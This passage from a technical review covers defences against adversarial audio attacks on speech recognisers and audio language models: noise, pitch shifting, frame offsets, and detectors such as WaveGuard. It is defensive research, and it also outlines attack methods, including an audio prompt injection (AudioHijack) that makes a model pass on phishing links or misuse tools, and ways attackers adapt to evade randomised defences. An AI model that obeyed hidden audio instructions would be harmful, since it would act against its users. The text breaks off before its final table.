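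Noise reduction did better than added noise on every measure, but these attacks did not account for either defence, and a neural noise reducer gives the attacker a second network to fool. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) shows that imperceptible perturbations can make such networks output speech that is less intelligible than their input. Adding Gaussian noise protected them reasonably well, but only when it was loud enough to harm their normal performance. Some defences combine the two steps. AudioPure, which Zhang and colleagues used in their tests, adds noise to the recording and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into clean sound step by step.

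*Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the *SpeechGuard* team, notes that processing the audio can make a model less useful. The team instead trained their models to refuse harmful questions with perturbations already added. Under their strongest attack, the larger model responded safely to 71% of 66 harmful questions, compared with 48% after ordinary safety training.

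### Setting the level

For a speech recogniser, $s=0.01$ is a reasonable starting point if the speech has a typical amplitude of about 0.05. In tests by Żelasko and colleagues, $s=0.001$ had little effect and $s=0.1$ made the transcripts useless. With Whisper, $s=0.02$ may be usable, though it raised the WER on benign speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. For an audio language model, noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 48 dB may be enough against very quiet perturbations, which means $s=0.0002$ for the same speech.

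Fixing the SNR is better than fixing $s$, because a fixed $s$ gives quiet speakers more noise relative to their speech than loud ones. The program measures the speech level of each recording and sets $s$ from it. For an SNR of 14 dB, $s$ is a fifth of the speech level. The measurement should cover only the parts where someone is speaking, because long pauses lower the average.

The right SNR depends on the recogniser and the recordings. As with the sampling rate, a defender can find it by testing ordinary speech, this time with noise added at SNRs of 40, 30, 20, 15 and 10 dB, and stopping before the WER climbs steeply. The recordings should include the background sounds of real use, because speech that is already noisy, such as speech from a busy kitchen, can take less added noise.

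If noise at even 20 dB causes too many transcription errors, training the recogniser on noisy speech can reduce them. In the 2021 tests on DeepSpeech2, this cut the WER at $s=0.02$ from 63% to 16%, while voting without training cut it only to 50%. Voting is worth adding after training if the system can run 16 transcriptions per recording. If retraining is impossible, the noise has to stay lower, and combining noise reduction with voting recovers part of the lost accuracy.

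Three mistakes can make the defence useless without any visible sign. The first is adding noise on the wrong scale. A program that stores samples as whole numbers up to 32,767 needs noise with a standard deviation of 328 to match $s=0.01$, and if it adds 0.01 instead, nothing changes. Measuring the standard deviation of the difference between the noisy and original recordings will reveal this. The second is starting the random number generator from the same value every time. The noise is then identical for every recording, and an attacker who learns it can treat it as part of the recogniser. The third is saving one noisy copy and transcribing it 16 times, which gives the same transcript each time, so voting among them adds nothing.

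## Pitch shifting: moving every frequency by the same ratio

Pitch shifting moves the perturbation and the speech together to other frequencies, leaving the perturbation at nearly full strength, whereas added noise masks it at its original frequencies. Shifting the pitch up or down protects the recogniser only if it reduces the perturbation's effect more than it reduces the recogniser's ability to transcribe the speech.

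### Stretching and resampling

Musicians measure pitch changes in semitones, the steps between neighbouring piano keys. Twelve semitones make an octave, which doubles the frequency, so a shift of $s$ semitones multiplies every frequency by

$$r=2^{s/12}$$

Shifting up by one semitone multiplies every frequency by 1.059, two semitones by 1.122 and four semitones by 1.260. A negative $s$ lowers the pitch, and shifting down by two semitones multiplies every frequency by 0.891.

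Playing a recording 12.2% faster would raise its pitch by two semitones, but would also shorten it. A pitch shifter therefore stretches the recording first, without changing its pitch. A three-second command of 48,000 samples becomes 53,878 samples long, and resampling it back to 48,000 restores the original length and raises every frequency by 12.2%.

The usual tool for the stretching is a phase vocoder. It cuts the audio into overlapping windows, for example of 512 samples starting every 128 samples, and puts them back together with their starts further apart, here about 144 samples. Simply moving the windows apart would spoil the sound. A 500 Hz tone completes four cycles in 128 samples (8 milliseconds) but four and a half in 144, so neighbouring windows would be half a cycle out of step and would partly cancel each other.

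The vocoder corrects this by working out the exact frequency of the sound in each narrow band of the spectrum. It measures how far the phase advances from one window to the next, and then advances the phase at that same frequency over the new, longer gap:

$$\omega_k=\Omega_k+\frac{\mathrm{wrap}(\Delta\phi_k-\Omega_k R_a)}{R_a},\qquad \psi_k\leftarrow\psi_k+R_s\,\omega_k$$

Here $\Omega_k$ is the centre frequency of band $k$ in radians per sample, $\Delta\phi_k$ is the measured phase advance, $\psi_k$ is the new phase, and $R_a$ and $R_s$ are the old and new gaps (128 and 144). The function "wrap" adds or subtracts multiples of $2\pi$ until the result lies between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The strength of each band stays the same.

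Shifting a recording sampled at 16,000 Hz up by two semitones pushes everything above 7,127 Hz past the 8,000 Hz limit, where the resampling filter removes it. A downward shift of the same size removes nothing, but it leaves the range above 7,127 Hz empty.

### Ratios, hertz and resonances

Frequency shifting, by contrast, adds the same number of hertz to every frequency. A 120 Hz voice has harmonics at 120, 240 and 360 Hz. A pitch shift of two semitones moves them to about 135, 269 and 404 Hz, which are still multiples of the lowest, so the result sounds like a higher voice. Adding 100 Hz moves them to 220, 340 and 460 Hz. The upper two are not multiples of 220 Hz, so the voice sounds metallic. Recognisers' training data probably contains very little speech like that.

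An ordinary pitch shift also moves the formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels. Raising the pitch by two semitones moves formants at 500 and 1,500 Hz to 561 and 1,684 Hz, as if the speaker's vocal tract were 11% shorter. Some programs avoid this by estimating the smooth outline of the spectrum, shifting the harmonics and then restoring the original outline.

Preserving the formants should make the speech easier to recognise, but it probably also weakens the defence. A mel spectrogram records mostly the spectral envelope, particularly in the wide upper bands. If a perturbation has changed that envelope, a formant-preserving shifter will restore the changed version. A defender therefore has reason to prefer an ordinary shift, which moves the formants too.

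### Where the perturbation goes

Raising the pitch by two semitones moves a component at 1,000 Hz to 1,122 Hz. In an 80-band mel spectrogram covering 0 to 8,000 Hz, the component moves up about two bands under one common formula for the mel scale and three under the one Whisper uses. The table gives the displacement in Whisper's bands, calculated from the bands' positions.

| Shift up | 1,000 Hz becomes | Bands moved at 200 Hz | Bands moved above 1,000 Hz |
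|---|---|---|---|
| 1 semitone | 1,059 Hz | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 semitones | 1,122 Hz | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 semitones | 1,260 Hz | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 12 semitones | 2,000 Hz | 5.4 | 18.0 |

A two-semitone shift moves everything above about 300 Hz by at least one band. If an attack adds a little energy to band 40 at a certain moment to turn one letter into another, the shift moves that energy to band 43, where it may have no effect. The shift disrupts the words less because men, women and children say the same vowel with formants at different frequencies, so a recogniser trained on many speakers relies more on the pattern of the formants than on their exact positions.

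The same tolerance can help the attacker. The shift moves the perturbation and the speech together, so a perturbation that imitates the pattern of another speech sound still imitates it afterwards. A perturbation spread over many bands is also more likely to have some part moved to a frequency where it does harm.

The attack on Qwen2-Audio by Sadasivan and colleagues shows how this might happen. While optimising their noise, they randomly removed up to ten frequency bands at a time, so the attack could not depend on any one of them. They later changed the sampling rate, probably without restoring it. If so, the digital file still worked when shifted up 3.9 semitones or down 3.2, although they had not optimised it for either shift, but failed at 8.8 up and 5.8 down. The speed would have changed too, so this is only indirect evidence about pitch shifting, but it suggests that a small shift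 will not stop every targeted attack.

### Three changes at once

Besides moving the frequencies in a recording, a pitch shifter moves sounds slightly in time relative to the recogniser's frames, and the phase vocoder adds distortions of its own. Any of these effects could break an attack.

In *Defending and Detecting Audio Adversarial Example using Frame Offsets*, Gong, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of misaligned frames alone. Their defence adds a few milliseconds of silence before the recording, which leaves the perturbation's samples and their alignment with the speech unchanged. But if the recogniser starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds, 5 milliseconds of silence makes each frame begin halfway between two of the old starting points.

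For $a$ samples of silence and $h$ samples between frame starts, the distance from each new frame to the nearest old one is

$$\min\bigl(a \bmod h,\ h-(a \bmod h)\bigr)$$

This is largest when the silence lasts half a step. It falls to zero when the silence lasts a whole step, because the old frames then reappear after one extra frame of silence.

They first tried the defence on a classifier of ten spoken commands, using an attack that evolves its perturbations by trial and error. Half a step of silence cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 5.6%. This beat resampling through 8,000 Hz, smoothing and rounding the samples in their comparison, though Yang and colleagues had cut the success rate of the same kind of attack to 3.2% by downsampling. Half a step also worked best against the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, while a whole step left the attacked transcripts almost unchanged.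 This suggests that the defence works by changing the alignment of the frames rather than through the silence itself.

Rajaratnam and colleagues found something similar with a detector that lengthens the audio by 1% and pans it (changes the balance between the left and right channels). In a one-second command, this lengthening moves the end by 10 milliseconds, so the misalignment grows from zero at the start to a whole frame step at the end. The detector caught 82.4% of attacks, twice as many as their band-pass filter did, with about 65 false alarms among 1,800 benign recordings. Their test does not separate the effect of lengthening from that of panning.

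Such attacks fail because they fit one set of frames too closely. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (Markert, Müller and Böttinger, 2020) traces this overfitting to the way recognisers such as DeepSpeech divide up the audio, and proposes a way to generate attacks that reduces it. Gong and colleagues anticipated that an attacker who knows the length of the silence could add enough to complete a whole step. They therefore chose a random length between a quarter and three quarters of a step, and the defence still worked. But an attacker can optimise over random offsets too. Sadasivan and colleagues found that adversarial noise survived time shifts if it had been optimised with them, but failed otherwise.

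Pitch shifting usually misaligns sounds by less than 5 milliseconds. When the vocoder spreads its windows apart, each sound stays roughly the same distance from the centre of its window. With 32-millisecond windows and a shift of two semitones, a sound at the edge of a window ends up about 1.7 milliseconds out of place after resampling, and most sounds move less. A shift of four semitones raises this to 3.3 milliseconds, and 128-millisecond windows would make the misalignment four times as large.

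The vocoder distorts speech because it treats all sound as a set of steady tones. This suits vowels, but it smears the burst of a "t" or "k" across a window and can give the voice a hollow, echoing quality. The smearing may spoil a perturbation that depends on precise timing, but it also makes short consonants harder to recognise.

A defender can estimate the three effects separately. Prepending 5 milliseconds of silence tests the effect of moving the frame boundaries. Shifting a recording up two semitones and then down two restores the original frequencies, so most of the remaining change is distortion, at roughly twice the level of a single shift. Moving the contents of the mel spectrogram up three bands, without altering the audio, tests the frequency change alone. If adding silence stops the attack as effectively as pitch shifting, it is the better choice because it degrades ordinary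 speech much less.

### Direct evidence

There is little evidence on pitch shifting as a defence, much less than for the other three transforms. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues applied random shifts of up to four semitones up or down. The word error rate (WER) was still 71% under their own attack, but only 10% and 13% under two earlier ones. For this test they used one recogniser, VibeVoice-ASR, and only English recordings. They averaged over all the shifts, so the results do not show whether four semitones worked better than one.

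Lemmond and Fitzgibbons, whose student project obtained good results with a low-pass filter, also tried "Hertz shifting". Rajaratnam and colleagues describe the project but give no figure for this method. The name suggests adding a constant number of hertz to every frequency, though the students may have meant an ordinary pitch shift.

The only evidence for audio language models is indirect and comes from Qwen2-Audio. These tests do not identify an attack that pitch shifting reliably stops, though one may well exist, and nobody should rely on pitch shifting without testing it on their own system.

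### The cost to ordinary speech

Pitch shifting seems to reduce accuracy only slightly for some large, recent recognisers. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, VibeVoice-ASR had about the same word error rate after pitch shifting (3.7%) as on speech with a little random noise (3.9%).

Changing the speed by up to 20% without changing the pitch raised the same figure to 57.5%. This is surprising because people's speaking rates vary by at least this much, and a fifth of the recordings should have kept their original speed. A fault in the processing is more likely to be the cause than the change of speed, which is a reason to listen to a few shifted recordings before trusting any error rate.

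In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested many recognisers on speech shifted up and down by 3, 6, 9 and 12 semitones. Canary, a recogniser from Nvidia, was much more sensitive to pitch shifts than the medium and large Whisper models, although it made fewer mistakes on clean speech. They suggest that Whisper's training data included film soundtracks and other processed audio.

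Smaller models probably lose more accuracy. Shah and colleagues measured the rise in WER under eleven effects, including pitch shifts, echo-like chorus and changes of speed, and combined the results into one score, adjusted for how badly each effect damages the sound. The score was 2.8 for the large Whisper model, 15.0 for Canary and 22.5 for Whisper base. Only two of the eleven effects were pitch shifts, so the ranking may be different for pitch alone.

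They also used a neural network to estimate how listeners would rate the quality of each altered recording, with higher scores meaning worse quality. Raising the pitch by three semitones scored 32, and lowering it by the same amount scored 38. For an octave, the scores were 46 up and 81 down. Downward shifts therefore seem to damage quality more, especially when they are large. But sound quality is a poor predictor of recognition accuracy. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB scored 70, although noise that faint has little effect on most recognisers.

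The loss of recognition accuracy should also depend on the speaker. Women's formants are typically about 15% higher than men's, or roughly two and a half semitones. Raising a man's voice by that much gives it formants that are common among other voices in the training data. Raising a child's voice by four semitones, say from 300 to 378 Hz, may take it beyond anything in that data, and so may lowering a very deep voice. Shah and colleagues compare male and female speakers, but only for whole groups of effects, so their figures cannot confirm this for pitch shifting alone.

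A constant pitch shift should not change the words in whole sentences of a tonal language, even though pitch distinguishes those words, because it preserves the ratios between pitches. In Mandarin, "ma" means "mother" with a high, level pitch and "hemp" with a rising one. After a two-semitone shift, a syllable that rises from 150 to 200 Hz rises from 168 to 224 Hz, which is the same ratio. Cantonese has several level tones that differ mainly in height, but listeners judge that height against the rest of the speaker's voice, which the shift also moves. A one-word command has no surrounding speech for comparison, so the shift could turn it into a different word. These are predictions, and a defender whose users speak a tonal language needs to measure how the shift affects recognition.

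### Choosing a range

A sensible test measures WER separately for shifts of one, two, three and four semitones in each direction. Averaging the two directions, or high and low voices, could hide a group of users for whom the system has stopped working. The limit is the largest shift at which the system still works for every group, which may be only one or two semitones for a smaller recogniser. Below one semitone the frequencies hardly change, and the silence used in Gong and colleagues' defence is an easier way to misalign the frames.

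Two checks will catch most errors in the program. A shift of two semitones up should move a 1,000 Hz tone to 1,122 Hz and leave a 48,000-sample recording at the same length.

A random shift is better than a fixed one, because an attacker who knows a fixed shift can treat it as part of the recogniser. The range should exclude shifts near zero. If every value between −4 and +4 semitones is equally likely, one recording in eight is shifted by less than half a semitone and gets almost no protection. Randomly choosing a size between one and three semitones and then a direction avoids this. The program should use one shift for the whole recording, since a change partway through would distort intonation and tone. Choosing the direction to suit the speaker, down for children and up for deep voices, would reduce errors, but the attacker could then predict the direction from the recording.

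Randomness adds less protection to pitch shifting than to noise injection, which uses 48,000 random numbers for a three-second command. A pitch shift depends on a single number in a narrow range, so an attacker can try a few dozen shifts across that range and look for one perturbation that still works after all of them.

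## Comparing transcripts to raise an alarm

Every transform described so far makes a recogniser somewhat worse at ordinary speech. A defender can avoid this loss by returning the transcript of the untransformed recording and transcribing the transformed copy only as a check. If the two transcripts differ a lot, someone may have tampered with the recording.

### The procedure

Hussain and colleagues designed WaveGuard to work in four steps:

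1. The recogniser transcribes the recording as it arrived.
2. The program applies a transform to a copy, and the recogniser transcribes the copy.
3. The program calculates the character error rate (CER) between the two transcripts.
4. If the CER exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the first transcript.

Write $C(x)$ for the transcript of recording $x$, and $T(x)$ for the transformed copy. The alarm sounds when

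$$\frac{\text{edits between } C(x) \text{ and } C(T(x))}{\text{length of the longer transcript}}>t$$

Edits are the character errors counted in CER, and $t$ is the threshold. Dividing by the length of the longer transcript treats the two texts alike, which makes sense because neither is known to be correct.

In one of WaveGuard's examples, the speaker said "this is no place for you", but the attacker had made Google's recogniser Lingvo transcribe it as "hey google". After resampling, Lingvo transcribed the sentence correctly. The attacker's text has 10 characters, counting the space, and the true sentence has 24, so turning the first into the second takes at least 14 insertions. At most five characters of "hey google" (the "h", the space, an "o", the "l" and the final "e") match characters in the true sentence in the same order, so the other five must be replaced. The total is 19 edits, which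 gives a CER of 19/24, or 0.79. This is above WaveGuard's threshold of 0.48 for resampling, so WaveGuard flags the audio as adversarial.

An ordinary user whose recording raises no alarm gets the same transcript as from the undefended system, so the defender can use a harsher transform for detection than for restoring speech.

The drawback is that when the comparison misses an attack, the program returns the attacker's text unaltered. In another of WaveGuard's examples, a perturbation built to survive room echo carried the command "hey google cancel my medical appointment". Rounding the samples to 6 bits, which WaveGuard also offers as a transform, changed the transcript to "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The six edits in 43 characters give a CER of 0.14, well below this transform's threshold of 0.26, so rounding would not have raised the alarm. Resampling the same recording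 produced a long garbled sentence with little resemblance to the command, so it would have raised the alarm.

### WaveGuard against unprepared attacks

Hussain and colleagues tested the detector on benign and attacked versions of the first 100 recordings in the Mozilla Common Voice test set. They used four attacks, none of which took the detector into account. Three were targeted: the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, and the two attacks by Qin and colleagues on Lingvo, one hidden by masking and one made to survive echo. The fourth was a universal perturbation, an untargeted signal that an attacker computes once and can add to any recording. It could change each sample by up to 400 steps on the 16-bit scale.

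The resampling defence lowered the rate to 6,000 Hz (the paper's table has "6000 kHz", a misprint) and then restored it to 16,000 Hz. The filtering defence used shelf filters whose cut-offs depend on the recording. The program finds the average frequency in each frame, takes the median over all frames, and weakens everything below 0.1 times or above 1.5 times that median. With a median of 1,500 Hz, for example, the cut-offs are 150 and 2,250 Hz. The gain setting of −30, presumably in decibels, reduces the amplitude outside that range to about 3% of its original value.

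The table gives the share of recordings, attacked and benign together, that the detector labelled correctly.

| Attack | Resampling | Shelf filters |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 99.5% |
| Hidden by masking | 100% | 100% |
| Made to survive room echo | 100% | 100% |
| Universal, untargeted | 88% | 86% |

Shelf filtering rarely restored the speaker's words in the published examples, but it detected the targeted attacks almost perfectly.

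The universal perturbation is harder to catch because it doesn't aim for a particular sentence. It turned "why didn't o call you back" (DeepSpeech's slightly wrong transcript of the benign recording) into "there ae little ied ne callyuack", which still shares some letters with the original. The transform therefore changes the transcript less than it would if the attack had produced an unrelated command. Some of the misses may also be harmless, since the universal attack succeeded on only 81% of recordings by the researchers' own criterion, a CER above 0.5 between the benign and attacked transcripts.

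These results come from a small test. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 benign recordings could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 3%, since a detector with that rate would raise none in 100 recordings about one time in twenty. At that rate, a busy service would see many false alarms.

The transforms take little time compared with transcription. On an ordinary server processor, DeepSpeech took 2.54 seconds per recording and Lingvo 4.21 seconds, while resampling took 0.15 seconds and filtering 0.035 seconds. Most of the added computation comes from the second transcription. If the system runs both transcriptions at the same time, the user hardly waits longer, but the service needs about twice as much computing power.

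### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and the number of attacks caught. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of benign recordings flagged, for every possible threshold. Tao and colleagues used the area under this curve (AUC) as the measure for their random filter.

The AUC is useful for comparing detectors before a threshold is chosen, but it gives equal weight to parts of the curve that no defender would use. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. The paper's detector doesn't use transcripts. It estimates, in each of the 12 layers of a speech model, how many independent directions the features around a recording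 vary in, and a small classifier uses these estimates to separate attacked recordings from benign noisy ones. For one attack on the model WavLM at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 dB, the AUC was 0.92, but with the threshold set to catch 95% of the attacks, the detector also flagged 43% of the benign recordings. At 20 dB, the AUC was 0.97 and the false-alarm rate was still 20%.

Hussain and colleagues chose each threshold to give the most correct labels on a separate set of 50 recordings and their attacked versions. The threshold for resampling was 0.48 for both DeepSpeech and Lingvo, and the thresholds for filtering were 0.32 for DeepSpeech and 0.31 for Lingvo. But the thresholds for rounding the samples were 0.44 for DeepSpeech and 0.26 for Lingvo, so it is not safe to reuse one system's threshold on another.

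Choosing a threshold to maximise the number of correct labels also treats a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad, in a test where half the recordings are attacks. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, chose their threshold the same way, on a much larger set of 900 benign and 900 attacked Common Voice recordings. They used DeepSpeech, the Carlini and Wagner attack and the same comparison by CER, but their transform adds a little noise and removes it with a diffusion model. With a threshold of 0.57, the detector caught between 94% and 98% of the attacks, depending on the length of the recordings, and flagged between 19% and 24% of the benign ones. The overall accuracy of 87% to 88% obscures this high false-alarm rate.

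Their transform is partly responsible for the false alarms. On benign recordings of three to four seconds, it lowered DeepSpeech's character accuracy from 86% to 67%, so the two transcripts often differed even without an attack. A harsh transform therefore causes false alarms even if the user never sees the transcript of the transformed audio.

A better method is to set the threshold using only benign speech. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), which studies systems that recognise who is speaking, sets its thresholds to reach a chosen false-alarm rate on clean recordings, then counts the attacks caught. A defender comparing transcripts could run the detector on 10,000 ordinary recordings and put the threshold where only ten of the CERs exceed it, which gives a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand on similar recordings.

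The recordings should include difficult cases, such as very short commands and sounds other than speech. In a very short command, a single letter can decide the result. If the transform changes the transcript from "yes" to "yet", the CER is 0.33, which is enough for an alarm at WaveGuard's threshold for filtering. For sounds other than speech, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that the small Whisper model hallucinated text for 73% of recordings and large-v3 for 87%. If Whisper hallucinates different sentences for the original and the transformed copy of a door slam or a humming fridge, the detector will raise an alarm. Checking for speech before the comparison should prevent most of these alarms.

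### Detectors for single words

Two studies from 2018 tested detection on the classifier of ten spoken commands, using an attack that evolves its perturbations by trial and error. Rajaratnam and colleagues used six transforms: four kinds of audio compression (MP3, AAC, Speex and Opus), a band-pass filter, and panning combined with a slight lengthening. Each transform that changes the recognised command counts as one vote for an alarm. Requiring two votes gave the best balance on a training set, and this rule caught 91.2% of attacks with a precision (the share of alarms that are real) of 93.5%.

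Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how much noise a recording can take before the recognised command changes, rather than applying one fixed transform. The program adds random noise of up to 50 steps on the 16-bit scale, then raises the limit by 50 at a time until the command changes. That limit is the recording's score, and a low score indicates an attack. They repeated this with the noise confined to each of four 2,000 Hz-wide bands and combined all five scores with a method based on decision trees. The combination detected 93.5% of attacks with a precision of 91.8%.

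The last column of the table gives the share of benign recordings flagged, calculated from the other figures and the test set sizes.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision | Benign recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speex compression alone | 88.5% | 93.7% | 6% |
| Six transforms, two votes needed | 91.2% | 93.5% | 6% |
| Six transforms, three votes needed | 88.1% | 96.1% | 4% |
| Noise at all frequencies | 93.1% | 89.8% | 10% |
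| Noise at 0–2,000 Hz | 94.5% | 88.3% | 12% |
| Noise at 6,000–8,000 Hz | 91.5% | 82.0% | 19% |
| All five noise tests | 93.5% | 91.8% | 8% |

Combining methods improved detection only slightly. The vote of six caught fewer than three percentage points more attacks than the best of the six methods alone, and the five noise tests together were only slightly better than plain noise at all frequencies. The two studies are not quite comparable, because Rajaratnam and Kalita left out 128 attacks that had failed to fool the classifier, while the earlier study kept them.

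Results for single words may not carry over to sentences. A classifier with ten possible answers usually gives the same answer when "stop" is slightly noisy, so any change is suspicious. The transcript of a long sentence may change by a word after faint noise even without an attack, so the detector has to measure the size of the change. But an attack on a sentence has to control many more frames and may break more easily. Filtering missed most of the attacks on single words but caught nearly all of the targeted attacks on sentences tested in WaveGuard, although the filters, recognisers and attacks all differed.

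Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) tried noise flooding on whole sentences in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*. The AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 for three versions of Whisper, but only 0.70 to 0.73 for an older type of recogniser built from convolutional and recurrent layers. Finding the right noise level also took 7.36 seconds per recording on a powerful graphics processor, which is too slow for a voice assistant.

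### When attacks are rare

In all these tests, about half the recordings were attacks. In real use, nearly every recording is benign, and this changes what an alarm means. Let $q$ be the share of recordings that are attacks, $R$ the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $F$ the share of benign recordings that it flags. The chance that an alarm is real is then

$$\frac{qR}{qR+(1-q)F}$$

Suppose one recording in 100,000 is an attack, and the detector catches every attack and flags 1% of benign recordings. A million recordings would then include 10 attacks and produce about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a thousand would be real. The table shows the same calculation for other false-alarm rates.

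| Benign recordings flagged | False alarms per million recordings | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The detector of Kühne and colleagues is close to the top row. Under these conditions, the vote of six transforms, which has a precision of 93.5%, would raise about 7,000 false alarms for each real one.

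Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that a system for ordinary users needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. They report that WaveGuard caught a very high share of two of the targeted attacks without flagging any benign recording. But a test with 100 benign recordings cannot distinguish between the last three rows of the table. To be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, a defender would have to test about 300,000 benign recordings without a false alarm. Collecting that many is realistic for a large service, which could run the detector silently for a while and count the alarms.

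The rate of one attack in 100,000 is an assumption, and nobody knows the true rate for most services. It is probably far lower for a family's smart speaker than for a bank's telephone line, where a successful command is worth money. Attacks may also come in bursts, during which a much larger share of alarms would be real.

### Whisper and other current models

Pizarro and colleagues' own detector leaves the audio unchanged. The same recogniser transcribes the recording at three levels of numerical precision, and the detector calculates the average word error rate (WER) between the transcripts. Lower precision rounds the numbers inside the network more coarsely, which hardly affects benign speech but can disrupt a finely tuned attack. The detector takes 0.08 seconds per recording.

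They compared it with two other detectors that need no transform. One, from Yang and colleagues, transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. It failed on recordings of one or two words, which they had to leave out. The other, *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023), uses the probabilities that a recogniser assigns at each step to every possible next piece of text. It measures how those probabilities are spread, because attacked recordings tend to have a different spread from benign ones.

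The table gives the range of AUCs across three versions of each recogniser, for 200 benign recordings and 200 targeted attacks that were not designed to evade the detectors.

| Detector | Whisper | Older recurrent recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing numerical precisions | 0.77–0.86 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Comparing part with whole | 0.91–0.96 | 0.81–0.83 |
| DistriBlock | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.97 |

DistriBlock was the most consistent and needs only one transcription, but it also needs the recogniser's probabilities, which a commercial service may not give its customers. A customer who receives only text can still compare transcripts. The comparison with DistriBlock did not include resampling or filtering, so it does not show how well WaveGuard would work on Whisper.

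The scores also show why counting false alarms is better than estimating them from a bell curve, as Pizarro and colleagues do. For one recogniser, the benign scores had a mean of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 1.75. Scores cannot fall below zero, so nearly all recordings must have scored zero and a few must have scored very high. The few high scores cause the false alarms, and a bell curve describes them badly.

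Audio language models are a harder case because they answer a recording instead of transcribing it. Two sensible answers to the same question may share few words, so the CER between them means little. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) presents AudioHijack, an attack that hides instructions in a recording, for example to make the model pass on a phishing link or misuse a tool. The researchers adapted WaveGuard by comparing the model's scores for possible next words before and after each transform. The AUC stayed below 0.6, little better than guessing, whether the transform was resampling, filtering, rounding or a speech-coding method.

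Two reasons have been suggested for the method's poor performance. One is that the perturbation works by convolution, as a room does when it adds echo, and the transforms do not remove it well. The other is that the scores vary too much to be a reliable signal. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a better way of comparing answers might still make the method work. Asking the model for a transcript instead of an answer would make CER usable again, but the attack may change the answer and leave the transcript unchanged.

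Other detectors did better on the same attack. Hiding part of the audio from the model and comparing its scores gave an AUC between 0.71 and 0.85. Asking the model whether its response fitted the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms. The best detector measured how much of the model's attention went to the recording compared with the user's instructions, and caught 93% of attacks with a precision of 98%. It requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers trained it on examples of attacks, so it may do worse on other kinds of attack.

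### After an alarm

Since most alarms will be false, the response should cause an innocent user little inconvenience. Blocking an account or discarding a recording is too severe. A voice assistant can ask for confirmation before it acts, preferably by a tap on a screen, because an attacker who plays a file through a loudspeaker can also play a recorded "yes". Captioning software can mark the passage as doubtful. Medical dictation software can keep the audio and ask the doctor to check the text.

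False alarms are often useful. Rajaratnam and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly recognised 92.7% of the benign recordings that the vote of six transforms did not flag, but only 40.4% of those it flagged by mistake. Most users whose commands were wrongly flagged would therefore have had to repeat them anyway.

The defender can also ignore alarms on harmless transcripts. A targeted attack has to put a dangerous command into the original transcript, so an alarm on "what's the weather" hardly matters to a voice assistant. Suppose one recording in fifty asks the assistant to make a payment, unlock a door or do something equally sensitive. Then only 20,000 of a million recordings are worth checking, and a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 200 false alarms instead of 10,000. If the 10 attacks are all in this group, about one alarm in 21 is real. Ignoring harmless transcripts does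 not work against untargeted attacks, which can damage any sentence.

After an alarm, the transformed transcript may be the wrong one to return. It sometimes contains the speaker's real words, as with "this is no place for you", but the transform often garbles them, and after a false alarm the original transcript is usually better. If a person will check the text, the program can show both.

Several alarms from the same source deserve more attention than one, but they may share a benign cause, such as a strong accent, a poor microphone or a noisy kitchen. If 1% of benign recordings raise a false alarm, the chance of two in a row is one in 10,000 only if the errors are independent, and a shared cause makes it higher. A defender should therefore compare the source's current alarm rate with its past rate before suspecting an attack.

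## Choosing among the transforms and combining them

To choose one transform, a defender needs to compare them all against the same attack. In the fullest recent comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested resampling, pitch shifting, band-pass filtering and several heavier treatments on the recogniser VibeVoice-ASR. They did not test noise injection alone, though one of the heavier treatments includes it.

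### The same attack under different treatments

The program for their transfer attack, T-SemAttack, describes the recording in four ways, using the internal features of three public speech models and a simple numerical summary of the spectrum. It then alters the audio so that each description differs as much as possible from that of the original:

$$\min_d\ \sum_{k=1}^{4}\cos\bigl(f_k(x),\,f_k(x+d)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_i|d_i|\le\frac{8}{255}$$

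Here $f_k$ produces description $k$, and the cosine is 1 when two descriptions point in the same direction. Further terms keep the perturbation quiet and hide it behind louder sounds where possible. The perturbation is capped at about 0.031 on the −1 to 1 scale, which is generous. Volunteers rated the resulting sound quality at 3.0 out of 5, and Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café.

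The recordings had a sampling rate of 24,000 Hz. For resampling, the program picked 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 Hz at random and then restored the original rate. It shifted the pitch by a random amount of up to four semitones in either direction, and it centred the band-pass filter at a random frequency between 100 and 6,000 Hz.

The table gives the WER on English recordings. Without a defence, the attack raised the WER from 1.4% to 103.9%. The last column gives the share of that rise that each treatment undid.

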